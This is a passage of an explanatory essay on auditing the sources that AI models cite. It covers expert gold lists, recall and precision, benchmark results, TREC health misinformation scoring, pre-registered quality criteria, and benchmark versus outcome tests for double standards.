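She then writes a question that fits the studies. If the panel considered only trials in healthy adults, "Does this supplement prevent colds?" is too broad, because an assistant could reasonably cite a good trial in children. She also records the date of the panel's last search, which may be well before the guideline came out. Studies published after that search can't be on the list, so she shouldn't penalize the assistant for citing them.

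Finally, she matches papers to studies. One trial can produce a preprint, a main article and a follow-up paper, and an assistant that cites any of them has found the trial. Automatic matching can miss many papers. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built gold sets from 422 published meta-analyses by searching for each listed title in PubMed, a database of medical papers. On average, they matched only 51.6% of the titles. An assistant that cited one of the unmatched studies would get no credit, so the auditor should check failed matches by hand.

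Systematic reviews are easier to use than guidelines. A Cochrane review lists the studies it included and those it excluded, with reasons. Most tests of AI tools therefore use reviews.

### Recall and precision

Let G be the gold source set and A the set of studies the assistant cites. Recall is the share of the expert list that the assistant found, and precision is the share of its citations that are on the list:

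recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

Suppose the panel in the supplement example relied on 12 trials, 4 favourable and 8 unfavourable. Each of the assistant's ten pages leads to a different study, and six of those studies are among the panel's 12. Recall is 6/12, or 50%, and precision is 6/10, or 60%.

Recall depends heavily on how many sources an assistant cites. An assistant that cites ten sources can include at most 10 of the 12 trials, and if the list had 50 trials, its recall couldn't exceed 20%. A short answer with excellent sources can therefore have low recall.

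Neither number shows whether the assistant is slanted, so the auditor should also calculate recall separately for each side:

| | Favourable trials found | Unfavourable trials found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even selection | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| One-sided selection | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 50% |

An assistant that picked six of the twelve trials at random would miss all four favourable ones only about 3% of the time. The panel had accepted all twelve, so it would also be hard to argue that the assistant left out the favourable trials because they were too weak to cite. They might still have been smaller or harder to find.

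### How AI assistants score

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, turned 20 new Cochrane reviews into questions for three assistants. They asked each question four times in each of three roles (patient, clinician and researcher), which gave 720 answers. The prompts told the assistants to find individual studies and not to use existing reviews.

| Assistant | Studies cited per answer | Precision | Recall | Jaccard similarity between repeats |
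|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% | 0.56 |

(The last column covers only the cited studies that Cochrane had included.)

Gemini had the highest precision and the lowest recall because it cited so few sources. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so four citations could cover less than a fifth of a typical list. Across all 720 answers, the assistants found 74% of the included studies at least once, so they could find most of the studies, but a single answer gave only a selection of them.

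That selection favoured large trials. With each doubling of a trial's size, the odds that an assistant would cite it rose by 50%, enough to raise a 50% chance of citation to 60%. This could be good judgment, since larger trials usually give more precise results, but the assistants may also have cited large trials because they tend to be better known. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

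Other tests have mostly found lower recall. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit, an AI research assistant, against four published reviews. Its recall averaged 39.5% and its precision 41.8%. They compare this precision favourably with the original searches' 7.55%, but Elicit had already screened its results, whereas the 7.55% was calculated before the reviewers screened theirs.

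Their counts also help separate access from selection. Elicit missed 125 of the publications in the four reviews. It found and then rejected 34 of them, including one that met every criterion but scored 4.8, just below the cut-off. It never retrieved the other 91, although 76 of those were in the database it searches, so lack of access explains only 15 of the 125 misses.

In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies in four glaucoma reviews. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT's deep research mode found 11 of 23 relevant papers on dental implants. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and newer agents found at most 25%.

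Unlike these figures, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* tests whether an assistant's sources are better than a search engine's. It covered two topics, and people judged the relevance of the results afterwards. Two PubMed searches returned 134 results, of which 41 (31%) were relevant. Every AI tool had a higher share of relevant results, although some invented references. But Perplexity needed 44 prompts to find 42 relevant papers. On this evidence, the chat tools were better at leaving out irrelevant papers than at finding more relevant ones.

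### Medical audits without an expert list

An auditor can also grade the types of sites an assistant cites. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy through Google. Two team members sorted the 144 most common websites by credibility, with health agencies, hospitals and scientific journals at the top and shops and social media at the bottom. The bottom group accounted for 17% of the links in AI Overviews and 35% of those in ordinary results.

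This departure from search results looks like an improvement, and a similar change would remove the shop pages in the supplement example. It's weaker evidence than a match with a guideline, though, because a hospital's page can be out of date. AI Overviews also contradicted Google's featured snippets, the short extracts it shows above the results, about a third of the time when both appeared. Some of these conflicts were about safety, such as whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese.

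An assistant can cite a good study and still misreport it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether cited sources supported the medical statements in AI answers. Sometimes they didn't, even when the links worked and the model had retrieved documents. A citation to a real trial would count fully toward recall and precision even if the assistant had reversed the trial's result, so the auditor has to check the accuracy of the answers separately.

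### The TREC Health Misinformation track

From 2019 to 2022, the TREC search evaluations included a Health Misinformation track, which treated a wrong page as harmful instead of merely irrelevant.

For TREC 2021, the organisers wrote 50 questions such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" and took the answer to each from a source they considered credible. Assessors had time to grade pages for 35 of them. They graded how useful and credible each page was and whether it supported the treatment, without consulting the organisers' answers. The organisers told them to ignore correctness when judging usefulness, because people who don't recognise misinformation find it useful.

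*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) explains how the organisers turned these grades into two rankings. The helpful ranking puts correct pages from the most credible sources at the top. The harmful ranking contains the incorrect pages and treats those from excellent sources as the worst, presumably because readers are most likely to believe them. The organisers gave each search system a separate score for how closely its results matched each ranking.

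| Search system | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search of the whole collection | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25 search of a collection chosen for credibility | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Best systems given the correct answer | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

The second system is a fairly clear example of curation. It restricted the collection to pages that seemed credible, regardless of their answers to the question, and both scores improved.

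In the best systems, a person instead reworded each question to agree with the official answer, and the software then moved pages that supported that answer up the list. This is slant, even though the answer was right. An auditor who used only these scores would give her highest marks to an assistant that decided on the answer first and then looked for support. She needs the separate credibility grades to see whether the assistant also preferred strong pages to weak ones.

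A system can do well without being told the answer. In 2022, according to Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, the best automatic system scored 0.350 for helpful results and 0.089 for harmful ones, compared with 0.169 and 0.140 for a BM25 search. (The grading had changed, so scores from the two years aren't comparable.)

Each official answer came from a single web page, which is a much lower standard than a guideline panel's. For "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", the organisers relied on the WD-40 company's website, where the answer is no. A company that advises against a use of its own product is probably telling the truth.

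### How far experts agree with each other

A recall of 50% against one expert panel's list is bad if a second panel would have found 95% of the studies on that list, but good if it would have found 40%. Researchers who compare reviews of the same topic often count how many studies the reviews share, which gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect between panels.

If k out of c reviews include a study, the chance that one of them picked at random, other than the one in hand, also includes it is (k − 1)/(c − 1). Averaging this over all N entries on the reviews' lists gives

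expected recall = Σ k(k − 1) / (N(c − 1))

with the sum running over the different studies. Two sets of reviews happen to have the same number of reviews and studies:

| Topic | Reviews | Different studies | Studies in only one review | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity programmes | 8 | 28 | 22 | 17% |
| Depression around childbirth in Ethiopia | 8 | 28 | 7 | 37% |

The physical activity figures come from *How explicable are differences between reviews*. Of its 28 studies, 4 appeared in two reviews, 2 in five, and the rest in one, so the reviews' lists have 40 entries in total and the expected recall is 48/(40 × 7), or 17%. *Prevalence of perinatal depression in Ethiopia* describes the overlap among its eight reviews as "very high", yet one review would find only 37% of another's studies on average.

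In *Psychosocial interventions for families with minor children affected by parental cancer*, the overlap between pairs of reviews ranged from 2.2% to 37.8%. The most similar pair shared 14 of their 37 combined studies, so each list would contain roughly 55% of the other's studies.

These figures probably understate how well two careful panels would agree if they worked at the same time on exactly the same question. The Ethiopian reviews came out between 2018 and 2021, so the earlier ones couldn't include later studies. Reviews also differ in which people and treatments they cover, and so do guidelines. *The Systematic Guideline Review* found that the scope of 16 heart failure guidelines varied considerably.

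Expert agreement still limits how closely the assistant can be expected to match a panel's list. If a second panel on the supplement relied on ten trials, seven of them from the first panel's list of 12, its recall would be 58%. The assistant's 50% is only one trial lower, so the auditor has no good reason to criticise it for the six it missed, though she could reasonably ask why it missed a trial that both panels used.

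ChatGPT's 63% is higher than any of the figures for reviews, but the comparison isn't fair because the topics were different and ChatGPT's questions came directly from the review that supplied the answers.

Panels that rely on the same studies can also reach different conclusions. According to *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, ADHD guidelines share most of their evidence but are especially likely to differ where there are no good trials. Some then use expert opinion, while others use individual studies. A gold source set is therefore a better standard for which studies to cite than for what to conclude from them.

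### Problems with expert lists

Expert lists go out of date. A panel may have finished its search three years ago, and an assistant that cites a large new trial instead of a small old one has chosen better than the list. Leaving later studies out of the precision calculation solves part of this problem. The auditor should also check the listed papers for retractions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim to the relevant passage in a particular version of a document, so its developers can find and recheck the affected claims when a guideline changes.

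Panels may also favour their own work, their colleagues' work or a company that pays them. *European Non-Communicable Respiratory Disease Research, 2002-13* found that British papers made up 23% of European asthma research but 40% of the European papers cited in 20 asthma guidelines. For French papers the figures were 11% and 5%. *Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines' evidence base* (Pallari, Fox and Lewison, 2018) similarly found that guidelines from the European Society for Medical Oncology mostly cited research from Western Europe.

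Like the assistant's 40-point gap, these figures could reflect either the panels' preference for familiar names or the better quality of British asthma trials. An auditor can read the members' declarations of interest and compare panels from different countries with different funding. If all the panels use the same trial, favouritism is a less likely explanation.

A study that isn't on the list may still be good. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, including four randomized trials of fertility treatments. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 62% of the studies in an average answer were on Cochrane's included list, 11% were on its excluded list, and 27% were on neither. If all the studies on neither list were good, precision would be 89% instead of 62%. Excluded studies may also be sound, since Cochrane often excludes trials for testing a different dose or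 group of patients.

The auditor should report both ends of that range, or ask experts to grade the unlisted studies without telling them which assistant cited each one. For *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts compared answers from four AI research systems without using a fixed list. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and their system won.

An assistant might also score well because it has memorized the guideline or looks it up. Liu and colleagues chose reviews published after the models' training data ended, but that data could have included earlier versions. Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 27.5% of its answers despite the instruction not to use reviews, and the other two models may have consulted one without mentioning it.

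Copying a good guideline's references gives the user well-chosen sources, so I don't think it's a fault. But it is little evidence of how the assistant will choose sources when no guideline exists. To test that, an auditor should use lists published after the assistant's training data ends, block its access to them if she can, and see whether recall falls.

### Questions without a panel

Most public disputes have no equivalent of a clinical guideline. In social policy, the closest equivalent is a systematic review, such as those from the Campbell Collaboration, a research network roughly comparable to Cochrane in medicine. *Impact of financial inclusion in low‐ and middle‐income countries*, a Campbell review of reviews, counts a review published in several places as one and uses only the latest version. This is also a sensible rule for building a gold source set.

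Reference lists in social policy are usually a weaker standard than clinical guidelines. Randomized trials are rarer, so reviewers must choose which other study designs to accept, and on a question like the minimum wage that choice may affect the answer. An auditor should use at least two reviews by people who disagree, and give most weight to the studies that the reviews have in common.

For news and politics, she may have to use Wikipedia's list of sources that its editors have discussed repeatedly. The editors rate each source, for example as generally reliable or generally unreliable, and publish their arguments. They also change the ratings. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 Futurism report that Wikipedia had stopped considering the technology site CNET generally reliable after a scandal over AI.

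This list resembles a guideline much less than a social policy review does. Volunteers rate publishers, not studies, to decide what an encyclopedia may cite. The auditor also can't use the list to measure recall, because nobody expects an answer about the minimum wage to cite every reliable newspaper. The auditor could calculate the share of citations that come from reliable publishers, but an assistant could score 100% while citing only articles that support one side.

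## Fixing the quality criteria before looking at the results

Most disputed questions have no expert list, so the auditor has to write the quality criteria herself. If she writes them after seeing the assistant's citations, she can choose criteria that make almost any gap between those citations and the search results look like either good source selection or bias.

In the supplement example, 9 favourable and 15 unfavourable pages passed the first rule. Someone else might prefer a rule that accepts every page on a popular site.

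| Rule | Favourable pages that pass | Unfavourable pages that pass | Expected favourable share | Residual gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 9 of 31 | 15 of 25 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| Popularity | 20 of 31 | 16 of 25 | 56% | 26 |

About 64% of the pages on each side pass the popularity rule, so adjusting for quality this way barely changes the gap. Someone could therefore pick the first rule to defend the assistant or popularity to accuse it. Popularity is a poor guide to evidence, but it wouldn't seem unusual in a published audit, since Media Bias/Fact Check includes traffic in its credibility tier.

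The rules don't even need to have anything to do with evidence. If a rule passed 24 of the 56 distinct pages at random, the favourable share of those 24 would average 55%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.554 × 0.446 / 24 × 32/55) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 points. (The fraction 32/55 allows for the fact that no page can pass twice.) Somebody who tried 20 unrelated rules of this kind and kept the one with the lowest share would typically end up near 41%, which leaves a gap of only 11 points. Keeping the highest share instead would typically give 70% and bring back the whole 40-point gap.

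### How people rate evidence they dislike

An honest auditor can also tilt her criteria without noticing. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine the rest critically. They picked 48 of 151 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and had them read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people who took part online in 2014.

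The table gives the average ratings, from −8 to 8, of how well the researchers had conducted each study.

| Readers | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| 24 opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| 50 supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| 68 opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 | −2.81 |

The experiment's better-known claim, that mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, has held up less well. Guess and Coppock point out that every student read the same mixture, so there was no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side, both sides moved towards the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock know of no replication that found it by comparing attitudes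 before and after, although *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* calls genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome". The ratings are what matter to an auditor, and that part replicated well.

Even trained scientists seem to rate a study's methods more highly when they agree with its results. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent versions of an invented paper to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology, and 67 replied. The paper tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it later, which behaviourists denied. All versions described the same methods, but on a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave those methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they went against it.

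The paper also contained an accidental mistake, because eight children can't divide evenly into three groups. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. Groups this small can detect only large effects, so the true differences may well be smaller. But the pattern would be a serious problem in an audit, because a rater who looks harder for faults in favourable pages will find more of them, and all of them may be real.

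Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that graduate students and practising scientists also gave higher quality ratings to reports they agreed with. The practising scientists rated an invented telepathy experiment. According to Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler sent it to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. The sceptics favoured results they agreed with slightly more than the parapsychologists did, but the difference could be due to chance.

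Later studies reached similar conclusions. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, found that 94 participants rated a study's methods higher when the study confirmed their expectations. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, an experiment with 711 psychologists, presents its results as further evidence of the same bias. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates, so hiring experts as raters may not help.

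Marking down a surprising study isn't always a mistake, and MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that not every such bias breaks the norms of good reasoning. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the supplement doesn't work and thinks a trial is equally likely to be careful or sloppy. Either kind detects a real benefit 80% of the time, but a careful trial gives a false positive 5% of the time and a sloppy one 50%. If the trial finds a benefit, the probability that it was careful falls from 50% to

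(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.55) = 0.125/0.655 ≈ 19%

The sceptic reasoned correctly. But someone who started out 90% sure that the supplement works would put the same probability at 48%, so neither person's rating would help the auditor test for bias.

### What the protocol has to fix

Pre-specification means fixing the quality criteria and the analysis in writing before anyone sees the assistant's citations. The document is called a protocol in medicine, where reviewers write one before they collect studies. *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement* (2015) explains that a public protocol lets readers spot departures from the plan and judge whether they bias the conclusions. For an audit of supplement questions, it might look like this:

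| Item | What the protocol could specify | What the auditor could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 questions, drawn at random from a longer list | Drop the questions with awkward results |
| Baseline | The top 100 results from two named search engines, collected on the same day as the answers | Switch to the engine with the more convenient mix |
| Copies | Merge pages with a full-text similarity of at least 0.8, after checking that their stances match | Lower the threshold until enough pages merge |
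| Criteria | The page identifies a study with a control group and gives the number of participants | Add popularity, or remove a criterion |
| Weights | 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with 0.25 for a fail as a second analysis | Choose the weight that gives the preferred gap |
| Raters | Two people who have not seen the answers, and a third to settle disagreements | Replace a rater whose scores are inconvenient |
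| Gap that counts | 10 points, averaged over all the questions | Call 7.5 points large or small, as required |
| Changes | A dated log, with the results under the original plan as well | Present the final plan as the original one |

The threshold for the gap should allow three verdicts. If the whole 95% confidence interval is more than 10 points from zero in one direction, the gap counts as large. If the whole interval is within 10 points of zero, the auditor can report no important gap. Any other result is undecided. The threshold also determines how much data she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference from an expected share of 37.5%, she needs about 175 independent citations, and more if she wants to show that the gap exceeds 10 points.

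Because the auditor collects the assistant's answers on the same day as the baseline, the citations will exist before anyone rates a page. A colleague can keep them hidden and mix the cited pages with the baseline pages so that the raters can't tell which ones the assistant chose. The auditor can still try out her criteria on a few questions outside the audit. *COSMOS-E*, a guide for reviews of research into the causes of disease, says reviewers often need such a trial run, but warns against changing the protocol because of the studies' results.

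### How well researchers keep to their plans

Medical researchers have been registering clinical trials publicly since 2000, and since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has required registration before a trial begins. Researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, the main result by which readers should judge the treatment. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had changed a primary outcome. The rates varied so much that a new article could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68%. A change is much less worrying if the researchers admit it, but many of the articles didn't record whether they had.

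*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019; not the team that audited assistants) examined 389 trials. The 130 that had changed a primary outcome reported effects 16% larger on average than the others. Trials that change their outcomes may differ in other ways too, but adjusting for design, funding and risk of bias left the figure about the same.

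Rates in more recent samples are no better. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found changes in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found a major change affecting a primary outcome in 26 of 54 trials. Fifty-one had some substantive change, and the published paper mentioned it in only three of those. Many of these changes only clarified how an outcome was defined, and the sample is small and from one field.

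Review protocols are a closer comparison with an audit, because reviewers also choose among existing sources. Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols. In 64 of them (22%), the reviewers had changed at least one outcome, and only 4 of these reviews gave a reason. When the team asked lead reviewers why they had changed a primary outcome, 8 of the 28 who remembered said they had done so after reading the trials' results. The combined result was statistically significant in 54% of analyses when reviewers had added or promoted a primary outcome, compared with 33% when they had changed nothing.

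This was still an improvement. Earlier studies had found changes in 81% of Cochrane reviews from 2000 and 47% of those from 2005 and 2006. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, about a type of light therapy, found departures in 29 of 129 reviews, but only 6 were serious. Some changes are harmless. *Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* cites 47 Cochrane reviews, 43 of which had made a major change, and notes that reviewers may have to drop an outcome because none of the trials measured it.

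There is some evidence that committing to a plan reduces the number of positive findings. Parapsychologists tried an early form of the registered report, in which researchers submit their plan before they collect data. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research showing that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Researchers who volunteered may already have been more careful, so registration might not explain the whole difference.

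A protocol has little effect if nobody compares it with the finished work. In one trial, sending registration details to peer reviewers had no detectable effect on discrepancies. An auditor should therefore name an outsider whose only job is to compare the published audit with the protocol and list the differences.

### Hiding and reversing the conclusion

Fixed criteria still leave the raters some discretion, so the auditor should hide each page's conclusion from them where she can. She removes the headline, the results and any recommendation, and leaves the description of the study, the number of participants and the sources. Mahoney hid the results from one group of reviewers by telling them that the results section wasn't ready. They rated the methods 3.4, between the 4.2 from reviewers who saw welcome results and the 2.4 from those who saw unwelcome ones, but there were too few reviewers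 for either difference to be reliable.

Masking works well for trial reports but badly for testimonials, which contain little besides a conclusion. A rater may also guess the stance of a masked page from knowing that a shop published it. Masking can't make raters consistent either. Mahoney's reviewers expected their ratings of the methods to have a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. The auditor therefore needs clear criteria and at least two raters per page, even when all conclusions are hidden.

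To test whether the conclusion still affects the ratings, she can randomly give each rater either the original page or a copy with the conclusion reversed. The numbers have to change along with the words, as when Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in a graph and the matching data. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger test, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of the same trial. Those who read that the treatment made a difference gave the methods higher scores and found fewer errors.

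The orthopaedics reviewers may have preferred positive results in general, whatever they believed about the treatment. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment at a psychology conference that suggests a similar preference. Raters in the supplement audit might therefore favour pages that report a benefit even if they are sceptical of supplements, and the two tendencies could partly cancel out. Reversing the conclusions measures the combined effect, which is what the auditor needs.

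She should collect many ratings for this. If scores on a 0-to-6 scale have a standard deviation of 2, about what Mahoney found, she needs roughly 250 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference.

### Criteria that both sides accept

People who disagree about the supplement can also write the criteria together. *The Transparent Psi Project* used this approach for a study of psi, meaning supposed abilities such as seeing the future. Believers and sceptics commented on the study plan in rounds of surveys, and the organisers revised it until enough of the believers and sceptics approved. If they did not agree after four rounds, the project would end with "no consensus".

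The organisers also considered applying the approval rule to each side separately if one was much larger. This is a sensible precaution because, with 20 sceptics and 5 believers, a plan could get 80% approval with no support from believers.

Joint drafting makes it harder for either side to reject the result afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee good criteria. Each side may know roughly which pages a rule will exclude, and they could trade one bad rule for another. If they can't agree, the auditor can have each side write its own criteria, then publish the results under both sets. A verdict is much more persuasive if it holds under the opposing side's criteria than if it holds only under its supporters' criteria.

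### Reporting every reasonable version

Instead of choosing one set of criteria, the auditor can calculate the gap under all the reasonable ones, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Here are eight versions for the supplement, from four sets of criteria and two weights for failing pages:

| Criteria | Pages that pass (favourable, unfavourable) | Gap if failing pages count for nothing | Gap if they count for a quarter |
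|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter set | 6, 14 | 0 | 12 |
| First rule | 9, 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Looser set | 15, 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Popularity | 20, 16 | 26 | 25 |

The gap runs from 0 to 26 points, or from 0 to 20 if the protocol excludes popularity, which doesn't measure evidence. Both ranges cross the 10-point threshold, so the auditor couldn't reach a verdict even with enough citations to rule out chance. Adding two search engines and three copy thresholds would give 48 versions, and a computer can calculate them all in seconds.

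If 40 of the 48 versions showed a large gap, she shouldn't conclude that there is an 83% chance of slant, because all 48 use the same citations and somebody decided how many variants of each rule to include. It's more useful to see which choice changes the result. In the table, the gap depends heavily on how strict the criteria are, so critics and defenders should argue about how strict they ought to be.

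Chen and colleagues also reported 13 alternative analyses alongside the main one in their study of trials. Trials with changed outcomes reported larger effects in every analysis, but the excess ranged from 4% to 27%, and in four of the 13 it was not statistically significant. A reader can be fairly confident about the direction of the difference but much less confident about its size, which would have been hard to tell from the main estimate of 16% alone.

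### When fixed criteria go wrong

Criteria fixed in advance may turn out to be wrong. The auditor might learn only halfway through about the retracted trial behind three of the favourable pages that passed. Those pages shouldn't keep counting just because the protocol didn't mention retractions. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* cautions readers against assuming that a change is improper, and gives the example of reviewers broadening criteria that proved too narrow. The auditor should check the passing pages on both sides for retractions, then report both the 7.5-point gap under the original criteria and the corrected gap, which is close to zero.

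A more serious objection is that an auditor can choose criteria in advance because she knows how they will skew the results. If she knows the subject, she can guess that a rule against shop pages will remove mostly favourable ones. She can also ask the assistant the question privately before she writes the protocol. The registration date shows when she filed the protocol, but not what she had already seen. Medicine has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had registered 92 of 559 trials only after finishing them. Seeing the results early is even easier in an audit, because an assistant answers in seconds.

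An outsider can make it less useful for the auditor to look at the results early by drawing the questions at random after she has registered her criteria. The auditor can also borrow criteria written for another purpose, such as Cochrane's risk-of-bias form. It would also help to include some questions on which the weak pages lean the opposite way from the rest. For example, many poor pages about vaccines are unfavourable, so a rule chosen to remove favourable pages about supplements might remove unfavourable pages about vaccines.

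Publishing the criteria also lets websites and AI companies optimize for them. If a page passes by naming a study and giving the number of participants, a shop can quickly add both without improving its evidence. The auditor can register the protocol privately and release it with the results, as long as an independent registry records the date. She can also keep the questions hidden, as the SourceBench team does for its leaderboard. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to criticise bad criteria before the audit starts, so it's better to use criteria that are hard to fake. For example, a rater can look up a trial's registration number and check that the trial exists and matches the page's description. If a company tunes its assistant to cite more pages that pass this check, its users will probably get better sources.

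## Testing whether both sides face the same bar

An assistant can show bias by applying a double standard. For example, it might cite a favourable page about the supplement only if the page is excellent, but cite any unfavourable page that is reasonably good. The bar for an answer is the lowest quality of supporting source that the assistant will cite, so a double standard means different answers have different bars.

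For decades, researchers have looked for double standards at banks, police departments and academic journals. Their simplest tests can easily give the wrong result. But an auditor of AI citations has an advantage over most of these researchers, because she can read the pages the assistant skipped.

### Benchmark and outcome tests

A benchmark test compares how often a decision maker selects members of each group. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants for loans and 45% of Black applicants. The bank may be discriminating, or the two groups may differ in income, debt or something else that the researcher can't measure.

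So far, the supplement audit has been a benchmark test. If all ten citations come from the baseline, the assistant cited 3 of the 31 distinct favourable pages (10%) and 7 of the 25 unfavourable ones (28%). If all ten also pass the first quality rule, it cited 3 of the 9 favourable pages that pass (33%) and 7 of the 15 unfavourable ones (47%). The size of the difference between the two citation rates depends on the quality rule.

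The economist Gary Becker proposed an alternative, the outcome test, which compares the outcomes of the people selected from each group. Suppose 95% of the bank's Black borrowers repay their loans and 90% of its white borrowers do. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that this would suggest the bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally well qualified. The researcher doesn't need to know why the bank approved any particular loan.

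An auditor could compare the reliability of the favourable and unfavourable pages the assistant cited, measuring each page's reliability as the share of its checkable claims that are correct. If the cited favourable pages are more reliable than the cited unfavourable ones, the assistant may have set a higher bar for favourable pages.

### Testing journal editors with later citations

The nearest precedent is Smart and Waldfogel's *A Citation-Based Test for Discrimination at Economics and Finance Journals* (1996), which tested editors for bias by using an article's later citations as the measure of its quality. Editors decide how long an accepted article may be and where it appears in the issue, and both decisions were highly correlated with citations. Smart and Waldfogel therefore compared articles with the same length and position. If one group's articles got more citations than the others,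 the editors had probably underrated that group. To their surprise, they found that editors were biased in favour of authors from outside the top institutions.

An auditor could do something similar with an assistant that discusses some sources at length and mentions others only briefly. The space a source gets is a rough sign of how good the assistant judged it to be.

Editors may affect how often an article is cited by where they place it. Kok, Lippi and Becker (2026), in *The Visibility Premium*, studied 1,456 articles in the Economic Journal and found that those in positions 7 to 9 got 20% fewer citations over two years than those in positions 1 to 3. The journal ordered articles chronologically and later alphabetically, so the editors' opinions probably don't explain the difference. The effect of position mostly doesn't undermine Smart and Waldfogel's comparison, because articles in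 the same position get the same boost. But it makes the correlation between position and citations weaker evidence that editors can recognise a good article.

An auditor who measured a page's quality by its later traffic or links would have the same problem, because a citation from a popular assistant brings readers to the page.

### When both tests are wrong

Suppose an auditor pools pages from many supplement questions and measures their reliability. (These 200 invented pages are separate from the baseline in the main example.)

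| Reliability | Favourable pages | Unfavourable pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 60 |

The assistant has one bar of 0.6 and cites every page that meets it. It therefore cites 20% of the favourable pages and 40% of the unfavourable ones. The cited favourable pages have an average reliability of 0.65, and the cited unfavourable pages have an average of

(30 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.65) / 40 = 0.875

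Every page faced the same bar, but both tests wrongly make the assistant look biased. It looks biased against the supplement on the benchmark test, because it cites unfavourable pages twice as often. It looks biased in favour of the supplement on the outcome test, because it seems to require much higher reliability from unfavourable pages before citing them.

The benchmark test fails here because more of the unfavourable pages are good. The outcome test fails because the average reliability of the cited pages depends on both the bar and how far the pages exceed it. The 30 pages at 0.95 would pass almost any bar, so they provide hardly any information about where it is. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality because most of the selected cases are well above the bar.

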